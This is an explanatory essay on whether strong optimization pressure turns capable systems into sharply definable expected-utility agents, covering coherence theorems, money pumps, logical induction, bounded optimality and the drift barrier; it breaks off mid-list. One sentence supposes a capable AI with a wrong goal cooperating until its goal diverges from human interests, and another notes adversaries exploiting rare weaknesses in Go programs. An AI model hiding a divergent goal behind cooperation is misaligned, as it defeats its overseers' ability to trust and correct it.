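# Whether strong optimization makes agency sharply definable

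## The question and the terms it needs

An agent is a system that acts on its own behalf toward some goal. Philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists all treat people as the clearest case, and they apply the word to animals, companies and software with varying confidence. Nobody has produced a definition that classifies all of these without leaving many doubtful cases. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from causing harm, disagree about whether there will always be doubtful cases. Some think the doubtful cases are all weak systems, and that enough pressure to perform well turns any system into an agent of one exactly describable kind. Others see no reason to expect evolved organisms or trained machines to converge on one such kind.

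### From a thermostat to a person

A simple house thermostat switches on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. In the simplest design, a strip of two metals bends with the temperature and trips a switch. This keeps the house within a narrow temperature range as the weather changes. In *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the thermostat as one of the simplest mechanisms whose behaviour resembles wanting. A rock rolling downhill does not qualify, because it makes no detour around a ravine that would trap it. But the thermostat cannot predict or learn, so if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever.

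The bacterium *E. coli* does slightly more. Its readings of the sugar around it are very noisy, but it swims toward sugar by tracking the trend. While the concentration rises it keeps going; when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, described this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He also noted the oddity that biologists talk about the cell as gathering information and making decisions, while their models are chemical feedback systems in which nothing corresponds to a goal or a belief. *Transforming Agency* (2024) nonetheless counts a bacterium climbing a sugar gradient as a widely accepted paradigm of agency. Most people would not call a thermostat an agent, as *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting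 Agency* (2026) observes, although the visible difference between its behaviour and the bacterium's is little more than a short memory.

Unlike both of these, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, represented the consequences of its moves, searched among them and scored the results. It did nothing outside chess and nothing to keep itself in existence, whereas the bacterium constantly maintains itself.

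A firm can plan, sign contracts and outlive its founders while its departments work against one another. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* suggested that Google is probably more capable but less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees. People also make long plans and then sabotage them. In a 2023 essay on intelligence and coherence, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein calls humanity "a hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour and shifting objectives. Much of the later debate draws on this essay.

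The series has no fixed order and no line dividing agents from non-agents. Deep Blue ranks above the bacterium on planning but below it on self-maintenance. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, accordingly grades agents instead of separating them from everything else. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes the grades. A thermostat is a reflex agent, and a robot vacuum that remembers where it has been is one grade higher. A robot taxi that compares routes until it finds one that reaches the destination on time is goal-based. If it also scores the routes for time, cost and comfort and chooses the best trade-off, it is utility-based.

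Stricter definitions exist, but even under an exact definition, whether something counts as an agent can depend on what the observer includes in the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) uses four conditions: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Whether a thermostat meets them depends on where the observer draws the boundary and what the observer counts as its goal. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), an agent is, roughly, a system that would behave differently if it knew that its actions had different effects. An installed thermostat fails this test, but the thermostat together with its designers passes, because they would have built it differently for a different heater.

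### Pressure, preference and utility

Optimization pressure is any process that keeps or strengthens whatever scores well on some measure. Examples include natural selection, the survival of profitable firms, and developers releasing one version of a model and dropping the rest. Gradient training, the usual way of making neural networks, is another. A program measures the network's error on a batch of examples, calculates which small change to each numerical parameter would reduce that error, makes those changes and repeats. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training to follow instructions and finish tasks.

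A policy is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. Reward is a number that a training process assigns to the system's behaviour, and training strengthens whatever in the policy led to high reward. The trained system may or may not end up pursuing reward, or anything like it.

To prefer one option to another is, at a minimum, to be disposed to choose it over the other. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome:

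EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose the robot taxi assigns a utility of 10 to a prompt arrival, 8 to a slightly late one and 0 to a missed flight. The motorway is clear nine times in ten and otherwise so jammed that the passenger misses the flight, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The back streets always get the passenger there slightly late, so their expected utility is 8, and the taxi takes the motorway. If a missed flight had a utility of −20 instead, the motorway's expected utility would fall to 7 and the taxi would take the back streets. An expected utility maximizer is any system whose choices fit this pattern, whether or not it calculates expected utilities.

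A system is coherent if its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Under one of these axioms, a system that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

### Three things "crisp" could mean

A property is crisp if a precise definition of it leaves few systems as borderline cases. "Agency is crisp" can mean three different things.

- **Crisp behaviour:** what the system does fits one exact description, such as maximizing expected utility.
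- **Crisp structure:** the system has internal parts that an investigator could recognize as a goal, a world model (information from which the effects of actions can be predicted) and a planner.
- **A crisp goal:** the system pursues one stable goal across all the contexts it meets.

A system can easily have one of these without the others. A machine that read its moves off a gigantic table listing the best chess move for every position would play exactly like a perfect planner but have no planner inside it. Deep Blue had crisp structure, since its engineers could point to the search and to the scoring of positions. A person might plan with great care both at home and at work but lack a crisp goal, because they weigh money against leisure differently in the two places. Their behaviour could still count as expected utility maximization, because a utility function may assign different numbers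 to the same hour of leisure in different places.

Behaviour is also uncertain evidence of structure. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* gives the example of a brain whose body cannot carry out the actions it intends. The brain's capacity is intact, but an onlooker would see no sign of it.

Much of the dispute conflates these claims. When Sohl-Dickstein asked people to judge coherence, he put the question in several ways, asking both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. A participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that this merges at least two notions. The objection seems right, because a system might never undermine itself and still have no single goal.

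### The convergence argument

Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. With its implicit steps written out, it has four premises:

1. Strong and general optimization pressure removes dominated strategies, which are courses of action worse, by the system's own lights, than another it could have taken.
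2. A system with no dominated strategies left is coherent.
3. Coherence picks out one exactly describable class, the expected utility maximizers, and the members of that class are agents.
4. Highly capable AI systems will have been under enough pressure of this kind.

If all four hold, highly capable AI systems will belong to one crisp class, and the doubtful cases will lie among weaker systems.

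Yudkowsky illustrates a dominated strategy with a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for a taxi each time. After three rides, the traveller is back in Berkeley and has lost $150. This is a money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades that ends in a loss. The coherence route uses theorems about rational choice, which connect such losses with violations of the axioms, to infer "coherent" from "no dominated strategies".

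Pressure toward coherence can come from self-correction, selection or competition. Even a system with a jumble of shifting drives may notice the wasted $150 and change its behaviour, and an AI's programmers may notice it too. Reinforcement or natural selection would favour a variant that stays in Berkeley, even if nobody recognised the inconsistency. Some selection theorems, which are results about what a system must be like if it performs well, provide direct arguments for internal structure such as a world model, without relying on coherence. Competition adds rivals who exploit every mistake. *Agency and Coherence* argues that a network alone with its training data faces weaker pressure toward coherence than one surrounded by scheming, coherent agents, though the pressure adds up with enough training.

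In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński give two arguments for the last premise, either of which would be enough. The practical ways of building a powerful system already involve strong optimization, and a powerful system would go on to optimize itself. To avoid both, developers would have to apply a lot of computing power to known algorithms and then somehow stop the resulting system from modifying itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky has put the probability of the premise at 75 percent.

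His conclusion is also more modest than the four premises suggest. Perfect coherence requires too much computation for any real system, but he expects that people will be unable to predict any large, specific inconsistency in an advanced agent, because the agent can easily remove whatever a human can easily foresee. He allows for loopholes. A kind of pressure might produce great ability while overlooking some particular inconsistency, and a harmless inconsistency might not be worth removing. Even without the loopholes, the argument supports only the claim that the agent's behaviour would be crisp. It doesn't show that an investigator would find a planner inside, or that the utility function would amount to one stable goal.

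### Who holds what

Wentworth is the most hopeful about exact theory. He sees the ideal agent as a limiting case that real agents approach, with humans nearer to it than *E. coli* and both much nearer than a rock. He does not insist that expected utility describes that limit. When a real system that nobody can exploit fails to fit the theorems, he concludes that the theorems need revising.

Yudkowsky and Soares care more about what capable systems will do. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares argued that succeeding at long, difficult tasks more or less consists in returning to the same target after each obstacle, which he calls "wanting" in a behaviourist sense. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, likewise treats long-horizon problem-solving as essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. But Soares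 treats wanting as a matter of degree, makes no claim about a system's internals, and expects the targets to be "a tangled web of correlates" of what the training rewarded. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Yudkowsky write of a "messy steering function". These texts do not support critics' charge that the two men predict one tidy goal.

According to Issa Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the opposing mindset, in which intelligence resembles momentum more than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can write momentum down in an equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but no one can compute an organism's fitness from a few simple traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo doubted that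 intelligence is like momentum. He has since moved most of the way to the position he was criticizing, and in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* he now holds that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so economics and politics can inform work on AI.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputes the third premise. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes his argument that maximizing a utility function does not make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that such a function only has to rank the history that actually happened above every other. Shah still thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but he denies that the theorems show this. Grace (2021), in *Coherence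 arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the arguments do create some pressure toward goal-directed behaviour.

The other two doubters make predictions about real systems. Alex Turner, who earlier proved theorems about power-seeking in optimal policies, expects reinforcement learning to produce something more like a patchwork of motives and habits, each tied to particular contexts, that together score well. Sohl-Dickstein goes further and conjectures that greater intelligence brings less coherence. He reasons that acting only to maximize one utility function is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

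### Why the answer matters

MIRI spent years on the mathematics of idealized agents, hoping to understand powerful AI before anyone built it. That plan depends on strong optimization converging on one sharply defined class of agents, so that a theorem about the class will hold for future systems, whatever method produces them. Otherwise, the theorems may describe machines that no one will ever make. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* draws this conclusion about most safety work on strongly coherent agents, including decision theory.

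The expected dangers differ too. A capable system with a consistent wrong goal could cooperate until its goal diverged from human interests. Sohl-Dickstein thinks incoherent systems would fail in ways more like industrial accidents, with problems that would be obvious at every stage of development. Yudkowsky himself advises developers not to make safety depend on an advanced agent being coherent.

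## Which limit is meant, and why a limit may not be reached

The convergence argument concerns systems under "sufficient" optimization, but "sufficient" could refer to at least five quantities, and a result about one can easily be false of another. Two of them measure performance. Exploitability is the amount an opponent can extract from a system, and regret is the shortfall between the system's performance and the best possible on the same tasks. The other three are the variety of training tasks, the length of training and the computing power, all of which developers can increase directly. The argument holds only if those increases push exploitability or regret toward zero and the systems near zero belong to one crisp class.

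An agent that refuses every trade has zero exploitability, since nobody can sell it the round trip from Berkeley to San Jose and back, but its regret may be enormous because it also turns down good offers. An agent can also have very little regret and still be exploited. Theorists of repeated games usually measure regret against the best single fixed strategy in hindsight, which is an easier standard than the best possible play. A no-regret algorithm's average shortfall from that standard shrinks toward zero. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) describes an earlier result about bidders who use certain no-regret algorithms. The auctioneer can design a changing series of auctions that takes everything the bidder stood to gain. The bidder's average regret still goes to zero, because no fixed way of bidding would have done noticeably better in those auctions.

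A stricter standard, no swap regret, gives a learner more protection. A learner meets it if it would have gained nothing by replacing every use of one action with another, such as every low bid with a medium one. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) compared an opponent's earnings with what it could earn by committing to a strategy first and letting the learner respond as well as it can. The opponent can earn strictly more than this against some no-regret learners with more than two actions, but not against a learner with no swap regret. So even "zero regret" covers several limits, and a system can reach one of them while an opponent still exploits it.

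Longer training can't replace more varied training. A program could train on chess until nothing improved its play, and that training would still not determine how it behaved elsewhere. Unlimited computing power may define a perfect system that nobody can build. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfect chess by searching every legal line of play to its end. The method is correct because the number of lines is finite, but a program that always finds the right move eventually may take 10^50 times too long, according to Russell and Subramanian in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Deep Blue searched only a small part of the possible lines and estimated the rest.

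### Logical induction

Mathematics has an exact example of a limit with almost no guarantees about the steps leading to it. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already worked out every logical consequence of what it knows. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities before it has done the calculation.

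"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true, so a reasoner that gives the sentence a probability of 0.5 buys and sells shares at 50 cents. Each day, a slow process proves more theorems, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders place orders. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited sum before the proof arrives, and then gains 50 cents a day without end. The trader exploits the reasoner, in the paper's sense, because its possible losses are limited while its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

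Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm merges a growing list of traders, each with a budget, into a single trading firm. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, so the firm's total gains stay below $1. They also proved that the price of every sentence approaches a limit, since a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are coherent, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at $0.

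None of this restricts the prices on any particular day. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the reasoner would still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a finite profit from one bad day. On day 17 it might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B alone at 1 cent. No one can calculate how long to wait for good prices, either. A formula for the wait would give, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence was provable. One could then test a sentence by searching at the same time for a proof and for a price outside some margin after that margin's day. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. Together they would sort all sentences into provable and unprovable, which no algorithm can do for arithmetic.

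Logical inductors eventually assign correct probabilities to whole families of theorems long before the proofs are found. The probabilities they assign to two incompatible claims come to sum to no more than 1, even while both claims are undecided. But these guarantees also hold only for sufficiently late days, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It forms beliefs without making decisions, and its guarantee against exploitation covers only traders with limited computing time.

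### Flaws too small to remove

Real optimization stops after a finite number of trials, and chance affects each one. The following example is the author's own, with invented numbers. An episode is one attempt at a task. A flaw arises in 1 of every 10,000 episodes and lowers the reward for that episode by 0.01. Reward varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.3. On average, the flaw lowers reward by 0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001 per episode.

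Suppose first that the process compares whole systems by their average reward. The standard error of an average over N episodes, which is its typical random error, is 0.3/√N. For the loss to equal one standard error:

0.3/√N = 0.000001, so N = 300,000² = 90 billion episodes

With fewer episodes, the better system still has a slight advantage on average, but noise outweighs it. The calculation also underestimates how many episodes are needed, because it assumes the flawless system's average is already known.

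Now suppose that the process can credit or blame the affected decisions separately. It then needs to look only at episodes where the flaw arises, and there the loss is the full 0.01:

0.3/√n = 0.01, so n = 30² = 900 affected episodes

About 9 million episodes will contain 900 affected ones. *an advent of thought*, a post on the Alignment Forum, mentions 40 million games of self-play for AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. That is more than four times 9 million, but reaching 90 billion episodes would take more than 2,000 such runs. Whether pressure removes a rare flaw can thus depend more on how finely the process assigns credit than on how long it lasts. A flaw may also disappear without any pressure on it directly, if it shares a cause with a more common and more serious mistake.

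Population geneticists study a similar obstacle, the drift barrier. Gene variants spread or vanish partly by chance, because a limited number of individuals reproduce. *GTDrift*, a resource on genetic drift in animals, plants and other eukaryotes, states that chance dominates when |N_e × s| < 1, where s is the strength of selection on the variant and N_e is the effective population size, which is larger when chance has less influence. At an effective size of 10,000, selection has almost no effect on a variant that changes reproductive success by less than one part in 10,000. At 100 million, it can act on differences 10,000 times smaller.

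The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch has used this barrier to explain why organisms stop short of perfection. Most mutations are harmful, so selection favours more accurate copying of DNA. As *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* explains, each improvement leaves less harm to prevent, until the benefit of another is too small to overcome drift. In line with this, mutation rates fall roughly in inverse proportion to effective population size across a thousandfold range. Selection is also uneven within a single organism, where enzymes outside the central metabolism are on average about 30 times less efficient than those inside it. Growth rates show a similar pattern. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* reports that ciliates, single-celled organisms with unusually large populations, have maximum growth rates nearly ten times those of several other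 groups of the same size.

Researchers disagree about how many traits sit at the barrier. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* finds it unclear whether the theory explains differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* reports mutation rates well above the estimated barrier in every species examined, by a factor of more than 3,000 in baker's yeast. If those estimates are right, drift alone cannot explain why yeast doesn't copy its DNA more accurately. That weakens Lynch's best-known example, although the arithmetic of the barrier is still valid. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* bears most directly on convergence. It finds that populations under identical selection and mutation can end up with different average traits merely because their sizes differ.

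### The best program for a limited machine

Suppose that optimization had no noise and all the time it needed. The winner might still not look like an expected utility maximizer, because it has to run on a real machine. Perfect rationality, as Russell and Subramanian define it, picks the best of all possible mappings from observations to actions, whether or not any program could compute them in time. They propose bounded optimality instead, which picks the best program that a given machine can run:

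l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

V is the average utility that program l achieves on machine M in the set of environments E. Computation time affects this utility because the environment keeps changing while the program computes. A chess program that searches to the end of the game will lose on time long before it finds the right move.

One of their examples has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline falls at random between 0 and 10 seconds, and the machine then acts on the best answer it has. Running only the most accurate procedure is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, since it finishes in time in three cases out of ten. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other sequence beats that, so the best program here does not use the most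 accurate procedure.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives. At the best arrival rate, the optimal sequence of procedures outperformed the best single procedure by about 7 percent with no extra computing power, and it handled irregular arrivals better. They concluded that a limited agent should probably have a range of default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated. In their theory, the utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the program need not contain it. They agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be "neither elegant nor illuminating".

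In the 1970s, the statistician I. J. Good and the economist Herbert Simon had already proposed subtracting the time and effort of deliberation from the value of a decision. Cognitive scientists now apply the idea to people under the name resource rationality. On this view, a mental shortcut is rational if no other procedure the brain could run would do better after this subtraction. The approach needs independent evidence about how much to subtract, since a theorist who is free to assume the amount can justify almost any habit.

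Consistency, too, takes a lot of computation. Given a list of statements built from basic statements with "and", "or" and "not", and a probability for each statement on the list, checking whether the probabilities are consistent is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability, a standard problem in computer science. When every probability is 1, the two problems are the same, because the probabilities are consistent only if all the statements can be true together. Boolean satisfiability is NP-complete, and in the worst cases the time known general methods take grows exponentially with the number of basic statements.

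A machine that checked all its beliefs this way would miss its deadlines. This matters for the first premise of the convergence argument, that strong pressure removes dominated strategies. An inconsistent shortcut does worse than an ideal reasoner, but pressure can replace it only with something the machine can run. If every consistent program the machine can run does worse than the shortcut, the shortcut will survive.

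### What "approximately crisp" would have to mean

Defenders of exact theory can accept all this and reply that an approximation is good enough. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry gives an example of harmless inconsistency, in which an agent asked about a theorem alone might give it a lower probability than it later gives to the theorem together with a helpful lemma, because the lemma brought a proof to mind. Yudkowsky finds it plausible that advanced agents will strictly obey some bounded version of Bayesian rationality that allows for such cases, though he admits a large gap in our understanding of what that version would be. Logical induction fills part of that gap, for beliefs. A reply in *an advent of thought* appeals to experience instead, citing AlphaZero, which was far better than any human even though nobody found the truly optimal settings for training it.

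AlphaZero shows that a system's performance can come close enough to an optimum. Near-optimal performance does not make a system close to a sharply defined class, because two systems with nearly equal scores can differ in internal structure and goals. Distance from the ideal therefore has to be measured in the property under discussion, whether that is behaviour, structure or goal.

It also needs a known upper bound at levels of training and computing power that real systems will reach. Logical induction provides none. Russell and Subramanian's looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, comes closer. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on sufficiently complex problems as any other program does on the original machine. In the mail-sorting simulation, one general-purpose program on a machine four times as fast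 beat the specially optimized programs at every arrival rate tried. Russell and Subramanian speculate that designs of this kind would stay much the same across a wide range of machines. If they are right, a theory of limited agents might not need to be rebuilt for each new computer.

Small departures from the ideal must also have small consequences. The invented flaw above reduces reward by a millionth per episode on average, but by 10,000 times as much if an opponent can trigger it every time. Amateurs have beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into rare weaknesses. A theorem about ideal agents is a poor guide to a real one if someone is seeking out the situations where the real agent departs from the ideal.

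The number of borderline cases depends on how systems are distributed. If capable systems cluster near the ideal and weak ones lie far from it, a cut-off between the two groups will classify nearly every system. But if systems are spread evenly over the range, any cut-off is arbitrary, and agency remains a matter of degree even if the most capable systems are always the closest to the ideal.

Yudkowsky advises resting practical conclusions on his weaker claim, that people will be unable to predict any large inconsistency in an advanced agent. This claim needs no measure of distance, but it depends partly on how well people can predict, since an agent could be constantly inconsistent in ways no human can foresee. He therefore adds the assumption that people who cannot predict specific inconsistencies should reason about the agent as if it were coherent, and he knows of no relevant case where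 this fails. That may be sound advice for predicting what the agent will do, but it does not place the agent in a crisp class.

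## From avoiding sure losses to having a utility function

The traveller who pays for taxis in a circle loses $150. According to the convergence argument, a system that avoids such losses must behave as if it had a utility function. This does not follow from any single theorem. Defenders of the argument combine a theorem about preferences with separate arguments that agents who violate the theorem's axioms will lose something. Those arguments are much stronger for some axioms than for others.

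### The axioms and the theorems

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences an expected utility maximizer can have. Their theorem concerns lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, such as a 90 percent chance of $5 million and a 10 percent chance of nothing, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. For any lotteries X, Y and Z, the axioms are:

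- Completeness: the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that yields X with probability p and otherwise Z to a gamble that yields Y with probability p and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z. So Z is never so bad that the agent gives up X to avoid even the smallest risk of it.

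An agent satisfies all four exactly when some function u assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent likes X at least as much as Y if and only if

Σ P(outcome | X) × u(outcome) ≥ Σ P(outcome | Y) × u(outcome)

The numbers have no natural zero or unit, so doubling them all or adding 100 to each changes no choice. The theorem only connects one description of preferences with another, and doesn't involve losses. Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem, also without involving losses, that derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

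Dutch book arguments start from a set of bets that loses money however events turn out, called a Dutch book. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines someone who gives a coin a 60 percent chance of heads and a 70 percent chance of tails. This person values a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they will trade an apple for it and lose a fifth of an apple whichever way the coin lands. These arguments show that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, but they do not restrict what the agent wants.

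Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what the convergence argument needs. It concerns an agent that has a utility for every outcome but no probabilities for the states of the world. If no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in some, then under the theorem's conditions the agent's policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

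One of those conditions is that the agent can randomize. Suppose a bet on a coin costs $1 and pays $3 for a correct guess, so a bettor gains $2 or loses $1. Neither guess dominates passing, because each loses money when it is wrong. Yet passing never maximizes expected money, because whatever the chance of heads, one of the guesses has an expected gain of at least 50 cents. An agent that picks its guess by flipping a second, fair coin expects to gain 50 cents however the first coin lands, so passing is dominated and the exception disappears. The theorem's assumption about utilities is a bigger limitation. Utilities already rank every pair of results, so the theorem presupposes completeness and transitivity and cannot be an argument for them.

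### Money pumps and foresight

The axioms therefore need their own arguments, which Gustafsson (2022) tries to supply in *Money-Pump Arguments*. In his opening example, set in 1955, a professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, since each step up in rank costs only $500, but prefers C to A because $1,000 is a lot of money. The professor pays the dean $20 for each swap, exchanging A for C, C for B, and B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

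This works only on someone who treats each offer as the last. Suppose the professor knows that exactly these three offers are coming. At the third, the professor would swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave the professor with A and $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave the professor with C and $20 poorer, so the professor refuses. The first offer then amounts to C for $20, which the professor accepts. The professor ends up with a preferred contract at an acceptable price and avoids a sure loss.

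Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let the professor keep A, with no further offers. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B. If the professor refuses that too, the dean offers C in exchange for A. The professor would accept this last offer, so turning down B means getting C, and the professor would rather take B. The first choice is then between B and A minus $20, so anyone who prefers A to B by more than $20 pays, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

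This reasoning relies on decision-tree separability, Gustafsson's name for the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still open, not on those the agent has already turned down. The principle matters little here, but it becomes decisive when preferences are incomplete.

Money pumps against violations of independence are more contentious. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with each chance of winning halved, so under independence the preference should stay the same. In Yudkowsky's essay, a coin flip decides whether the person plays, and a switch selects the gamble. The person pays a penny before the flip to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin allows play, the person pays another penny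 to move it back to the certain $1 million.

Someone who foresees the second payment will not make the first. But they might pay a penny to lock the switch on the $5 million gamble, even if they could move it there and leave it alone for free. They wouldn't need the lock if they could stick to a plan. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that agents can drop the axiom without becoming exploitable, citing research on agents that keep to the policy they judged best in advance. Gustafsson rejects this defence and holds that the preferences are irrational.

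*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) extends the money-pump argument to people who care whether they know the odds. Such a person might rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. The argument does not assume that agents trust themselves to choose rationally after choosing irrationally.

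Nobody has found a money pump that guarantees a loss for agents that violate the continuity axiom. Such an agent may pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some outcome, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. In 2023 work on whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation, the philosopher Adam Bales points out that a system might do this deliberately. If it regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad, it would find a fixed payment worthwhile for any reduction in the risk.

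### Yudkowsky's argument and Thornley's reconstruction

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues from examples like this one. Alice starts with 8 apples and an orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and an orange. No consistent value of an orange in apples explains all three trades, and she would have had 3 more apples if she hadn't traded. Such examples support the contrapositive of the convergence argument's second premise, which is that if no set of probabilities and utilities fits an agent's choices, the agent is using a dominated strategy. If humans cannot see a powerful AI using such strategies, it will by default look to them at least approximately like an expected utility maximizer. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry reaches the same modest conclusion.

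Yudkowsky thinks the known theorems all point to one mathematical structure and that no rival theory has comparable support. He says in a footnote that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs. He refers readers to the complete class theorem for the proof.

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley reconstructed the argument with a stricter version of that premise. It holds that there are theorems stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its choices fit expected utility. The other premise is that advanced artificial agents will not pursue such strategies, and the conclusion is that their choices will fit expected utility. Thornley reviewed the theorems people usually cite and denied that any of them supports the stricter premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's are not about dominated strategies,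 Dutch books restrict only beliefs, and the complete class theorem assumes completeness and transitivity.

Shah replied that every theorem has conditions and that an English summary may leave some out. For agents with complete and transitive preferences, the complete class theorem does give the result. Thornley answered that those two conditions are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. The two also argued over the definition of "coherence theorem", but Thornley is right on this point whichever definition is used. Yudkowsky proposed to fill the gap with another money pump. If an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a cycle, and the agent won't object.

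### Trading with an agent that cannot compare

Having no preference between two things can mean indifference or an inability to compare them, and completeness rules out the second. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who cannot rank them may still be unable to when the egg comes with a dollar.

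Suppose an agent owns the egg and $100 (A+). It prefers A+ to the egg alone (A), but cannot compare the album (B) with either. A trader offers B for A+, and the agent accepts because it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent accepts again, so it has lost $100.

The agent's preferences did not compel it to make either trade. If it had stopped after the first, the trader would have given up an album for an egg and $100. Thornley adds a rule against taking any option worse than one already turned down, which removes even the risk of loss. An agent that follows this rule refuses A after giving up A+ for B.

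Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z, which is worse than Y. The rule excludes Y and leaves only Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have seen that both later options were worse than X and taken X instead of reaching this choice.

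Gustafsson rejects this kind of rule because it violates separability. Once A+ is gone, he argues, it is a sunk cost. A prudent agent should instead refuse to give up A+ in the first place, since what follows might be worse than A+ and cannot be better. He then builds a pump that exploits this caution. With the egg and the album, it works as follows. The agent owns the egg and cannot rank it against the album, even if one of them costs a dollar or two. It faces up to four choices:

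1. Pay $1 to keep the egg and stop, or go on.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg and stop, or go on.
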